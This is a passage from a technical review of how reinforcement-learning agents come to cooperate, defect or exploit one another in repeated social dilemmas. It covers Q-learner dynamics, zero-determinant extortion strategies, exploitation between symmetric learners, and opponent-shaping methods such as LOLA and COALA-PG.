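The proof depends on the shared table. When the estimate for defecting falls below the estimate for cooperating, both players switch in the same round, so the first attempt at cooperation earns 3. If each agent has its own table and the tables differ, one agent will usually switch first and earn 0 because the other is still defecting. The proof does not show that the first agent would keep trying until the other switches too.

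In simulations, independent agents still often cooperate. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Barfuss and Meylahn, *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, in which such agents cooperated most of the time. The agents moved between several strategies instead of settling on one, and on average they mostly played Pavlov. Because their strategies keep changing, the relevant measure for such a pair is the share of time they spend cooperating.

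Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, likewise gave each agent its own table. Cooperating cost an agent 1 point and gave the co-player 5, and γ was 0.999. All estimates initially favoured defection, and ε fell from 1 to 0.01 during training. On average over 100 runs, the agents moved from always defect to Pavlov. Pavlov only requires γ above 1/4 in this game, so the agents were far more patient than necessary.

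Geng and colleagues also report that grim trigger becomes unstable if γ is large and ε is small, although it meets the fixed-point condition without exploration. An example with the payoffs used here helps show why. Suppose both players are stuck in mutual defection under grim trigger, at ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.999. A player who cooperates loses 1 point, but there is a 1% chance that the co-player cooperates by accident in the same round, and then mutual cooperation resumes. Resuming it is worth about 177 points, so the chance of it is worth about 1.76, more than the point lost. The learner therefore stops following grim trigger. At γ = 0.9, the same chance is worth only 0.16, and grim trigger remains stable. Pavlov doesn't have this problem because it returns to cooperation after one round of mutual defection.

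Cooperation can also persist while the strategies keep changing. In another of Geng and colleagues' experiments, a population of agents learned which of 100 reactive strategies to use. They used actor–critic learning, in which one part of the agent estimates values and another uses those estimates to adjust the policy. The population passed through always defect, then tit-for-tat, then generous tit-for-tat. After that, it cycled endlessly between generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and roughly the reverse of tit-for-tat. Cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout the cycle.

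### Cooperation that collapses after two million rounds

Agents can cooperate for a long time without having reached a stable state of learning. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) studied two independent Q-learners with no memory of past rounds, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Such agents can't retaliate, so the game gives them no reason to cooperate. One pair still cooperated for about two million rounds before cooperation broke down.

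The agents used Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of an action depends on how far its estimate lies above or below the other. At the setting Goll and colleagues mostly used, an agent cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + exp(Q(D) − Q(C)))

An agent updates only its estimate for the action it just played. Two agents that start out mostly cooperating soon learn that cooperation earns 3 a round, or a discounted total of 15 at γ = 0.8. They rarely defect, so their estimates for defecting stay low. If an agent's estimates are 15 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, for example, it defects about once in 440,000 rounds. Each defection against a cooperator earns a reward of 5 and slightly raises the estimate for defecting, which makes another defection more likely, until cooperation collapses. Goll and colleagues call such a phase metastable, meaning that it lasts a very long time relative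 to the learning process but isn't an equilibrium.

In this pair, cooperation gave way to a second metastable phase, in which one agent almost always defected and the other cooperated about 27% of the time. After that, the two oscillated indefinitely. The same lag explains the oscillation, because each agent is always adapting to behaviour that the other has already begun to change. When one agent begins to cooperate more, the second agent's rewards rise, and it credits the increase mainly to defecting, the action it plays most. The second agent then defects almost always, which lowers the first agent's rewards and closes the gap between the first agent's two estimates. The first agent cooperates still more for a while, until the roles reverse.

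Whether the oscillation dies out depends on the discount factor. At this level of exploration, when the discount factor is below about 0.75, all the trajectories in Goll and colleagues' model settle where both agents cooperate about 23% of the time. Above 0.75, any initial difference between the agents leads to lasting oscillation. At 0.97, a pair that started out cooperating 90% of the time kept cooperating for longer than any feasible simulation could run, although this isn't a fixed point of the equations either. Earlier mathematical models didn't capture any of this behavior because they in effect updated both estimates every round, and they predicted that the agents would settle within a few hundred steps.

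High starting estimates removed the metastable phases. If both estimates start at 25, the highest possible return at γ = 0.8, neither action is undervalued just because it has rarely been tried, so the agents try both and soon find that defecting gives more reward. Optimism has the opposite effect in Bertrand and colleagues' proof, where it leads the agent to discover a cooperative policy that is actually a fixed point.

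Goll and colleagues' result doesn't imply that cooperation between agents with memory will collapse too. Two Pavlov players have a reason to keep cooperating if γ is high enough, and exploring defection more would confirm that it loses them more reward than it gains. But an observer who saw only two million rounds of cooperation couldn't tell whether it would last.

### When noise helps

If mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, random variation in the updates can move a pair of agents from one to the other. Geng and colleagues changed the amount of variation by changing the batch size, which is the number of rounds an agent averages over before it updates its estimates. The variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Agents that started in defection reached cooperation faster with small batches but stayed in defection with large ones.

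The game in this test was a one-shot stag hunt, with payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Noise moves the agents from defection to cooperation and rarely back, for two reasons. First, a defector loses only 1 by cooperating alone, while a cooperator loses 2 by defecting. Second, the observed payoff of cooperating varies between 0 and 4, so a lucky sample can make it look like the better action, while the payoff of defecting varies only between 1 and 2. Under Geng and colleagues' formula for rare exploration and large batches, the rate of each transition falls exponentially with batch size, and with these payoffs the exponent for leaving cooperation is 64 times as large as the one for leaving defection.

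The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a cooperative equilibrium that noise could lead agents to, but the one-shot version does not. Geng and colleagues say that this kind of noise moved their agents from always defect to Pavlov. That is plausible but not established, because they kept the batch size at 64 in that experiment while exploration was changing.

Exploration can also help without adding random variation. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied actor–critic learners that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. Let z be the logarithm of the odds that an agent cooperates, A the estimated advantage of cooperating over defecting, and η the weight of the bonus. In the model z changes at the rate

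A − ηz

Without the bonus, an agent that has long found defecting better develops a strong preference for it, which later experience can only gradually undo. The bonus makes old preferences fade, and z settles at A/η if the advantage is constant. If defecting is better by 1, the agent still cooperates 12% of the time at η = 0.5 and 34% at η = 1.5, which is often enough to discover when cooperating has become better. But if cooperating is better by 6, raising η from 1.5 to 5.5 lowers cooperation from 98% to 75%.

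Geng and colleagues tested this in a dilemma where any defection moves both players to a barren state, in which they receive no reward and have a 5% chance of leaving each round. At γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, about half of all starting policies led to cooperation. At η = 1.5, all of them did except those that rule out one action completely. Raising η further reduced how much the agents cooperated. The move to the barren state punishes defection in this game, so the agents never have to learn to retaliate. The experiment doesn't show whether moderate exploration would remove the defecting outcome in an ordinary repeated dilemma, where the threat has to come from the co-player's policy.

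### Comparison with human players

The favourable results for Q-learners come mostly from games in which defecting gains very little. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of games and compared the algorithms with people who played the same games. The payoff was 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The twelve games combined three payoffs for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) with four values of γ (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95).

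Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners in each game. Each learner had its own table and remembered only the previous round. Exploration decreased over time, and training ended once neither policy had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. They then measured cooperation over 1,000 further rounds without learning. They also ran four of the games with 240 human participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, and took human data for the other eight from earlier experiments. Human players kept the same partner within a repeated game and changed partners between repeated games.

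People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve games, and the difference was significant in eight. The table gives this difference in percentage points and the value of γ above which each cooperative policy is a fixed point, calculated from Usui and Ueda's formulas.

| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Pavlov needs γ above | Grim trigger needs γ above | Human lead at γ = 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 0.9 | At 0.95 |
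|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | not possible | 0.72 | 8 | 19 | 27 | 14 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 21 | 59 | 41 | 27 |
| 48 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 42 | 37 | 23 | 28 |

The algorithms' cooperation rate never exceeded 60%, while people reached up to 90%. At a cooperation payoff of 40 and γ = 0.75, both Pavlov and grim trigger are fixed points, and people cooperated about 60% of the time, but the algorithms did so only 0.35% of the time. The existence of a cooperative fixed point is therefore a poor guide to what independent Q-learners will do. (Some large differences, such as the 41 points at γ = 0.9, were not statistically significant. There were only 6 to 11 independent groups of people per game.)

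More exploration during training helped the algorithms in games where cooperation was easy to sustain and hurt them where it was difficult. In the standard setting, an agent tried each action in each situation about 20 times by chance alone. Kasberger and colleagues raised this to 1,000. At γ = 0.95 and cooperation payoffs of 40 and 48, the algorithms then overtook people by 2 and 4 points. But at γ = 0.95 and a payoff of 32, the human lead grew from 14 to 44 points, and at γ = 0.9 and a payoff of 40, it grew from 41 to 60.

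The comparison is imperfect. The human averages include rounds in which people were still learning the game, while the algorithms had up to a billion rounds of practice before they were measured. That should favour the algorithms, which makes their lower cooperation rates more striking. But people came to the laboratory with a lifetime's experience of cooperating, which the algorithms lacked.

The strategies also differed. People who cooperated mostly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The algorithms rarely used grim trigger. They used tit-for-tat, Pavlov, and a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift and describe as previously undocumented. It cooperates only after mutual defection, so it is the same policy as the lose-shift stage in Bertrand and colleagues' proof. The agents in that proof moved on from this policy, but some pairs of algorithms in Kasberger and colleagues'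 study finished training with it and kept cooperating every second round.

Neither lose-shift nor tit-for-tat is a fixed point when both players use it. Against another lose-shift player, for example, defecting after mutual defection earns 50 instead of the payoff for mutual cooperation and changes nothing afterwards. An agent that kept exploring would eventually learn this. In these experiments exploration fades away, so an agent can count as converged with estimates that more experience would have corrected. The algorithms' strategies also depended on how they were paired in training. When Kasberger and colleagues rotated partners within larger groups, people still cooperated more, but lose-shift disappeared among the algorithms and grim trigger became common.

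## How does one agent come to exploit another?

In most of the pairs described so far, both agents ended up earning about the same, whether a lot or a little. But a pair can also settle into an arrangement where one agent cooperates much more than the other and still has no reason to stop. This can happen when one agent sticks to a fixed strategy and the other's best reply is to give in. It can also happen between two agents that learn by the same rule and differ only in where they started.

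Two other patterns look like exploitation or begin as attempts at it. In the first, two agents take turns defecting on each other, as two tit-for-tat players do after one defects by mistake. Each receives 4 and 0 alternately and averages 2, so single rounds look one-sided but neither agent earns more overall. The turns can also be very long. In Goll and colleagues' pair of Q-learners, the roles reversed only as the agents' estimates drifted, so a short record would have shown one agent consistently exploiting the other. In the second pattern, both agents hold out for the larger share, and neither may get it. Both then average 1, and their record looks the same as that of two agents that always defect.

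### An extortion strategy, worked through

Press and Dyson (2012) discovered, in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, that one player can impose a fixed relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Extortion strategies use this to take the larger share of whatever the players earn above the payoff for mutual defection.

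Take a player that cooperates with probability 0.6 after the co-player cooperated and never after it defected. If the co-player cooperates in a share y of all rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a share 0.6y. With the payoffs used here, a player receives 1, minus 1 if it cooperates, plus 3 if the other player does. The averages are therefore

extortioner: 1 − 0.6y + 3y = 1 + 2.4y

co-player: 1 − y + 3(0.6y) = 1 + 0.8y

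and so

(extortioner's payoff − 1) = 3 × (co-player's payoff − 1)

The calculation depends only on how often the co-player cooperates, so neither a longer memory nor a change of strategy mid-game helps the co-player escape. The most the co-player can earn is 1.8, by always cooperating, and the extortioner then earns 3.4. That 1.8 is less than the 3 each player would get from mutual cooperation, but more than the 1 from mutual defection.

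This strategy is one of a family. If χ is the ratio the extortioner wants and φ is a positive number that sets how strongly it responds, Press and Dyson's formula gives these probabilities of cooperating for the payoffs used here:

| Last round | Probability of cooperating | χ = 3, φ = 0.1 | χ = 3, φ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 − 2φ(χ − 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Extortioner cooperated, co-player defected | 1 − φ(3χ + 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
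| Extortioner defected, co-player cooperated | φ(χ + 3) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns of numbers enforce the same 3-to-1 split. Setting χ = 1 and φ = 1/4 gives tit-for-tat, which enforces equal payoffs. Press and Dyson call the wider class zero-determinant strategies. They wrote the average payoffs as determinants of a matrix in which one column depends only on one player's strategy. If that player chooses the column to match a combination of the two payoffs, the determinant is zero, so that combination must average zero.

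Discounting changes the numbers slightly. Under the equations in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021), the extortioner must defect in the first round. At γ = 0.9, it must also cooperate with probability 2/3, instead of 0.6, after the co-player cooperates. A co-player that always cooperates then receives a discounted total of 18, and the extortioner receives 34.

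### Why a naive learner gives in

Against this extortioner, a learner's average payoff is 1 + 0.8y, so any change that makes it cooperate more also raises its payoff. If it starts by always defecting, Press and Dyson's formula for the gradient gives a slope of 0.8 for cooperating after mutual defection and zero for the other three situations, which don't yet occur. Once the learner begins to cooperate now and then, the other situations arise, and it becomes more likely to cooperate in those too. By the time it always cooperates, its payoff has risen by 0.8 and the extortioner's by 2.4. The extortioner doesn't need to know anything about the learner's algorithm.

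Press and Dyson had only numerical evidence that a learner would always get that far. They let it climb towards higher payoffs under many weightings of its probabilities, and it never got stuck. Chen and Zinger proved the result for a subset of these games without discounting, and Miyagawa and colleagues extended the proof to discounted games. Their theorem covers any learner that makes only changes that raise its payoff and continues until no further improvement is possible. The payoffs here meet the theorem's condition, because those for one-sided defection, 4 and 0, add up to more than twice the payoff for mutual defection.

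Not every partner exploits the naive learner, though. The table shows what happens if its partner never cooperates after a defection and cooperates with a fixed probability p after cooperation.

| Partner's p | What the learner ends up doing | Learner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | Always cooperates | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.6 | Always cooperates | 1.8 | 3.4 |
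| 0.8 | Always cooperates | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | Always cooperates | 3 | 3 |

The switch comes at p = 1/3, the same reciprocity threshold above which gradient learners move towards cooperation. A selfish partner does best just above this threshold, but there the learner gains little by cooperating. Each extra act of cooperation earns the learner 0.2 at p = 0.4, compared with 2 against tit-for-tat, so a greedier extortioner has to wait longer for the learner to cooperate.

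If the partner responds too weakly to what the learner does, the learner exploits the partner instead. For example, against a partner that always decides by coin flip, the learner ends up always defecting and earns 2.5 to the partner's 0.5. McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* that always defecting is the best response to most fixed strategies.

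They also found that real learners can fail to reach the payoff on offer. In 100 runs, they paired a policy-gradient learner with an agent that was learning to enforce equal payoffs, in a dilemma where long stretches without reward separated the rounds that counted. Some pairs quickly reached full cooperation, while others floundered. In a floundering pair they examined, the enforcing agent had made cooperation the learner's best option, but the learner had not learned to cooperate. An extorted learner has a weaker incentive to cooperate than one offered equal payoffs, so it could easily get stuck too.

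### Refusing to pay

A naive learner gives in because its update treats the extortioner's terms as fixed. Press and Dyson contrast it with a player that has a "theory of mind", meaning one that believes its opponent has a strategy and can change it. For such a player, extortion resembles the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusing the extortioner's terms lowers the victim's payoff by 0.8 a round and the extortioner's by 2.4.

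Whether the victim gains by refusing depends on how soon the extortioner yields. Suppose the victim defects until the extortioner agrees to mutual cooperation. At γ = 0.9, this is better for the victim than giving in if the extortioner yields within eight rounds. If the extortioner never yields because its strategy is no longer being adjusted, the victim loses in every round it refuses.

People seem to resist extortion. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier laboratory experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, in which people cooperated only half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, and the generous strategies earned more. The paper suggests that the participants may have had too little opportunity to learn, in which case the experiment is weaker evidence of how people behave after long experience.

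Extortion also fails against itself. If two players both use the 0.6 strategy and start by cooperating, the probability that either cooperates falls by 40% every round. It is below 1% after ten rounds, and from then on both earn about 1. (This assumes that the strategies are fixed. If both sides go on learning, mutual extortion can turn into cooperation.)

For this reason, extortion does badly in populations. If everyone extorts, everyone averages 1, but a single unconditional cooperator would average 1.8 and could spread. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), Adami and Hintze found that zero-determinant strategies evolve into less coercive ones unless they can recognise one another. According to *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013), evolution within the zero-determinant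 class leads to generous strategies, which cooperate fully with each other and lose more than the co-player does when cooperation breaks down. An extortioner has the same problem in self-play, because its partner is a copy of itself and never gives in.

### Can exploitation last if both agents learn?

With the payoffs used here, extortion can't last between two naive learners, so the extortioner has to stop learning. Once its victim always cooperates, the extortioner could raise its payoff from 3.4 to 4 by always defecting. If it is still a naive learner, its updates will lower its p from 0.6 to below 1/3, and the victim will then have no reason to keep cooperating.

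With other payoffs they can. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied two agents with the same payoffs, the same learning rule and the same kind of strategy. Player 1 cooperates with probability x_C after player 2 cooperated and x_D after player 2 defected. Player 2's probabilities are y_C and y_D. In a long game, player 1 cooperates in a share x of all rounds and player 2 in a share y, where

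x = x_D + (x_C − x_D) y  and  y = y_D + (y_C − y_D) x

The strategies change slowly enough for each agent to evaluate its actions accurately before it adjusts:

dx_C/dt = x_C (1 − x_C) · y · A

dx_D/dt = x_D (1 − x_D) · (1 − y) · A

Here A is what player 1 gains in the long run by cooperating once instead of defecting. The factor x_C(1 − x_C) slows learning when player 1 almost always makes the same choice and so rarely tries the other. The factor y appears because player 1 uses x_C only after player 2 has cooperated. Player 2 follows the same equations with the roles exchanged.

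Fujimoto and Kaneko mostly used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A then has the same sign as

(y_C − y_D)(4 − x) − (1 + y)

The first term is what player 1 gains from the extra cooperation that player 2 returns. The last term is the immediate payoff player 1 gives up by cooperating, which is 1 if player 2 defects and 2 if it cooperates. Player 1 therefore becomes more cooperative if player 2's reciprocity, y_C − y_D, is above (1 + y)/(4 − x). This threshold is 1/4 when both agents always defect and 2/3 when both always cooperate. If the payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, it would be 1/3 for all x and y.

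Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable in this model, but so is a range of unequal states in between. At the most unequal one, Fujimoto and Kaneko's equations give these values:

| | Exploiter | Exploited agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after the other cooperated | 3/8 | 1 |
| Cooperates after the other defected | 0 | 5/9 |
| Share of rounds in which it cooperates | 1/4 | 2/3 |
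| Average payoff | 3.25 | 1.17 |

The exploited agent has already optimised its strategy. Against this exploiter it would earn 1 by always defecting and 1.125 by always cooperating, both less than the 1.17 it gets. The exploiter would earn 3.22 by always defecting and 3 by always cooperating, so it wouldn't gain by switching to either. Both agents also punish defection to some extent, and the exploiter's punishment keeps the exploited agent cooperating.

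One agent can exploit another because defecting gains more against a cooperator (5 − 3 = 2) than against a defector (1 − 0 = 1). The exploiter's partner usually cooperates, so the exploiter has more to gain from defecting than its partner does. As an agent cooperates more, its reciprocating partner does too, which makes further cooperation less attractive. Each agent's payoff therefore peaks at an intermediate rate of cooperation, and learning returns the agent to that rate. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, both gains are 1, so there is no such peak, and only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable.

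This may be why several of the experiments described earlier didn't produce lasting exploitation. In the games that Foerster and colleagues and Wolfe and Plotkin used, defecting gained as much against a cooperator as against a defector. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's game, with the temptation at 1.1, it gained much less against a cooperator. However, Fujimoto and Kaneko derived their condition for agents that respond only to the other's last move, so it may not apply to agents with longer memories.

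### How the starting point chooses the exploiter

The rules favour neither agent, so their initial strategies decide which one exploits the other. Fujimoto and Kaneko illustrate this with four runs in which the payoff for mutual cooperation was 3.25 instead of 3. Player 1 always started close to tit-for-tat, with x_C = 0.9 and x_D = 0.1. Player 2 always started with y_C = 0.9, and only its initial forgiveness, y_D, varied between runs.

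| Player 2's initial forgiveness | Final outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | Mutual cooperation |
| 0.25 | Player 1 exploits player 2 |
| 0.65 | Mutual cooperation |
| 0.70 | Player 2 exploits player 1 |

In the first run, each agent punishes defection strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other. In the second, both become more cooperative at first, but player 2 also becomes too forgiving. Player 1 starts to defect more, and player 2 responds by cooperating even more, because player 1 still rewards cooperation.

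At 0.65, player 1 again exploits player 2 at first, but so severely that player 2 no longer benefits from cooperating and becomes less forgiving. This makes player 2 more reciprocal, which gives player 1 a reason to cooperate, and both agents end up cooperating fully. At 0.70, player 2 overcorrects. It punishes so heavily that player 1 becomes almost unconditionally cooperative, and player 2 then exploits it, even though player 1 started closer to tit-for-tat.

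This swing in punishment makes the basins of attraction intricate. An agent adjusts its forgiveness mainly while the other is defecting, so the correction builds up while the agent is being exploited and can overshoot. The further apart the initial strategies are, the more often the advantage changes hands before learning settles. A slightly different start can make learning settle at a different point in the swing, and this sensitivity is greatest near the edge of the basin for mutual defection. At the boundary between cooperation and exploitation, the outcome jumps from equal payoffs to very unequal ones. By contrast, when mutual cooperation paid 4.5, which removes the unequal stable states, if one start led to cooperation, so did every start closer to tit-for-tat.

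### What the result depends on

The agents in the model need accurate estimates of how the other will respond to cooperation and defection, which they can get because their strategies barely change while they are measuring. They don't need to know each other's payoffs or learning rules. They must also have separate policies, because if one policy controls both players, their expected payoffs are equal and lasting exploitation is impossible.

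An agent that takes more information about the last round into account can still be exploited by one that uses less. In *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2021), one learner could respond to both players' last moves and the other only to its co-player's. Against a fixed opponent, the better-informed learner learned more slowly but eventually earned more. When both learned together, from 10,000 random pairs of initial strategies, the less-informed agent usually exploited the other. Because the better-informed agent could take its own last move into account, it sometimes responded more generously to a defection, and the less-informed agent exploited this generosity.

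Differences in learning speed don't remove the exploitation either. Fujimoto and Kaneko let one agent learn up to 30 times as fast as the other, and the same range of unequal states stayed stable. The range shrank when both agents adjusted their response to cooperation faster than their response to defection, or the reverse, but the most unequal state stayed stable at every speed in the study.

Noise is a more serious threat, and the model doesn't include any. The unequal states form a continuous surface, and if a disturbance moves the agents along it, nothing brings them back. Repeated disturbances could therefore change how unequal the pair is, or move it off the surface. In the most unequal state, the exploiter earns only 0.03 more per round than it would by always defecting. Its per-round payoff has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so it would need several thousand rounds to detect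 the difference. If it missed the difference and stopped reciprocating, its partner would no longer have a reason to cooperate.

Under another learning rule, the resting points might be the same but not stable. Under any rule that follows each agent's own long-run payoff, strategies stop changing where both agents are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but whether they return there after a disturbance depends on how fast the rule adjusts each probability. Q-learners provide only indirect evidence. Goll and colleagues' agents played for the same payoffs and never settled into fixed roles, but they had no memory, so neither could reward the other for cooperating. The stable exploitation in Fujimoto and Kaneko's model depends on such rewards.

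## Does taking the other agent's learning into account make cooperation stable?

Naive learners don't account for how their own behaviour changes what the other agent learns. Since 2017, researchers have tried to include this effect in the learning update, and the resulting methods can reach cooperation where naive learners defect. But these methods also extort naive partners, and some do badly against copies of themselves.

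### The LOLA update

In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, Foerster and colleagues have agent 1 maximise the return it will get after agent 2's next update:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇θ₂ V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Agent 2's step is a naive one of size η, and it also depends on θ₁. If the step is small, agent 1's return is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇θ₂ V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Substituting agent 2's step and differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives

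θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇θ₁ V₁ + δη (∇θ₂ V₁)ᵀ ∇θ₁∇θ₂ V₂

The δ term is the naive update. The δη term multiplies how much agent 1 gains from each change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1's own policy affects agent 2's incentive to make that change. (∇θ₂ V₁ also depends on θ₁, but Foerster and colleagues leave that dependence out.)

For the same two coin-flippers at γ = 0.9, each extra act of cooperation by agent 2 is worth 3 points to agent 1. Agent 2's incentive to cooperate rises if agent 1 cooperates more after agent 2 has cooperated, and falls if agent 1 cooperates more after agent 2 has defected. The extra term works out to about 86η in the two states where agent 2 has just cooperated and −86η in the two where it has just defected. With η = 0.1, agent 1's slopes are as follows.

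| Last round, agent 1's move first | Naive slope | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | −2.25 | +8.61 | +6.36 |
| CD | −2.25 | −8.61 | −10.86 |
| DC | −2.25 | +8.61 | +6.36 |
| DD | −2.25 | −8.61 | −10.86 |

This pushes the agents towards tit-for-tat, although that strategy isn't written into the rule. With δ = 0.01, a single update takes agent 1's probability of cooperating to 0.56 after the co-player cooperated and 0.39 after it defected. At that rate, the third update would take both agents past a reciprocity of 0.37, above which the naive gradient also favours cooperation. But if η is below about 0.026, the naive slope outweighs the extra term and all four probabilities fall, so a LOLA agent has to assume that its partner learns reasonably fast.

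Predicting the partner's next learning step is not enough to make cooperation stable. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) examines Competitive Gradient Descent, which anticipates the partner's step and responds to it but does not account for how one's own policy affects that step. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with this method end up defecting against each other.

Foerster and colleagues ran LOLA in the same game, where naive learners had averaged −1.98 per round. Most pairs learned something close to tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06, while full cooperation scores −1. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, reran the exact-gradient version and got −1.04, so this result is solid. Foerster and colleagues also found that a naive learner would gain by switching to LOLA, and that an agent gained nothing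 more by anticipating that its partner uses LOLA. They take this as a sign that when both agents use LOLA, neither would gain by switching to another learning rule, at least among rules that follow local gradients.

### Three defects in LOLA

LOLA can move away from outcomes where naive gradient learning would settle. At a stable fixed point of naive learning, both agents' naive gradients are zero, but agent 1 may still prefer agent 2 to have a different policy. LOLA's extra term is then nonzero and keeps changing agent 1's policy. Willi and colleagues describe such agents as "arrogant" because each assumes that it can shape the other without having to adapt in turn. Stable Opponent Shaping, introduced by Letcher and colleagues in 2019, corrects the LOLA update so that it provably converges to stable fixed points.

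That guarantee is of limited help in a dilemma because it doesn't favour cooperative fixed points over others. The same push that unsettles good outcomes also moves LOLA away from bad ones. If both agents almost always defect, for example, they rarely reach the state where only the co-player has cooperated, so the naive slope there is close to zero. But LOLA's extra term in that state is large and positive, because repaying cooperation would give the co-player a reason to try it.

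LOLA is also inconsistent when both agents use it, because each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. Higher-order versions assume instead that the partner is a LOLA agent, then an agent expecting a LOLA agent, and so on, but this sequence doesn't always converge. Willi and colleagues measured the remaining inconsistency in a simple test game. With an assumed learning rate of 0.1, it fell from 0.08 for ordinary LOLA to 0.000002 at the sixth order, but with a rate of 1, it grew from 128 to 131,072.

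Their own method, COLA, avoids the sequence. It trains two neural networks to output updates f₁ and f₂ that satisfy

f₁ = α ∇θ₁ V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)  and  f₂ = α ∇θ₂ V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

where α is both the learning rate and the rate each agent assumes for the other. Each update is then correct about the other. COLA converges at a wider range of rates than LOLA, and its agents come close to the highest possible total payoff in the repeated dilemma. But they don't learn tit-for-tat there. Willi and colleagues also prove that consistent updates can still leave stable fixed points, which refutes the earlier suspicion that LOLA's inconsistency was to blame for this. LOLA's retaliation may even depend on its mistaken view of the partner.

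The third defect is that LOLA's behaviour depends on how the programmer represents the policy. Programs usually store a probability p as its log-odds, and a gradient step in log-odds changes p by only [p(1 − p)]² times as much as a step in p itself with the same η. At p = 1/2, that factor is 1/16. In the example above, the extra term therefore shrinks from 8.61 to 0.54 relative to the naive slope of −2.25, and all four probabilities fall. Two pairs of agents that behave identically and use the same η can thus start learning in different directions.

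*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduces POLA, which replaces the gradient step with a search for the policy that maximizes the return minus a penalty for changing the agent's behaviour. The penalty compares action probabilities, so it doesn't depend on how the policy is parameterized. POLA still has to assume a learning rule for the partner.

### Learning to shape over many episodes

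LOLA usually looks one update ahead, but an agent could gain more by influencing its partner across many updates. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game. The partner updates its policy after each episode, and the shaping agent chooses a new policy before each one. The shaping agent's reward is the sum of its returns over all episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then learn which sequence of policies steers the partner best, without differentiating through the partner's updates. In matrix games, though, the M-FOS agent observes the partner's policy.

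Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, drop that requirement. Their agent is a single recurrent network that remembers all the episodes so far, so it can detect how its partner changes. They also correct how such an agent assigns credit to its actions. If the partner averages over 100 parallel games before each update, an action in one game has a hundredth of the influence on the update that it would have if that game were the only one, but the updated policy then plays all 100 games. A shaping agent that counts only what happens later in the same game misses 99% of its influence. Their rule, COALA-PG, counts the later returns of all the games and scales down the immediate return to match.

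Whether the agents cooperated depended on this correction. Meulemans and colleagues trained a group of learning-aware agents together with naive learners. The learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with one another when trained with COALA-PG, but the same networks learned to defect when trained with M-FOS, which gives too much weight to the current episode. M-FOS had produced cooperation in earlier work, but that work used small policy tables and exact returns.

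COALA-PG agents also cooperated in a small grid world where two players eat apples and have to clean a river to keep the apples growing. When paired with each other, they shared the cleaning more equally and zapped each other less often than agents trained with other methods. They got naive learners to do most of the cleaning, but the naive learners still earned more than they did when paired with agents trained with other shaping methods.

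### How mutual extortion turns into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues explain these results in three steps, which they first tested on memory-one policies with exact gradients. In their game, a player scored 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting against a cooperator, and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

A learning-aware agent that trains with naive learners learns to extort them, even if it starts out always defecting, because it can observe that rewarding cooperation makes them cooperate more. If this agent then meets another extorter and both continue to learn, their policies become cooperative. In a group with both kinds of partner, extortion earns more reward than defection or plain generosity against naive learners, but cooperation earns more than extortion against other extorters. Across 32 training runs that differed only in their random seeds, mixed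 groups learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. The agents in those groups couldn't observe each other learning because they all updated only at the end of the long game.

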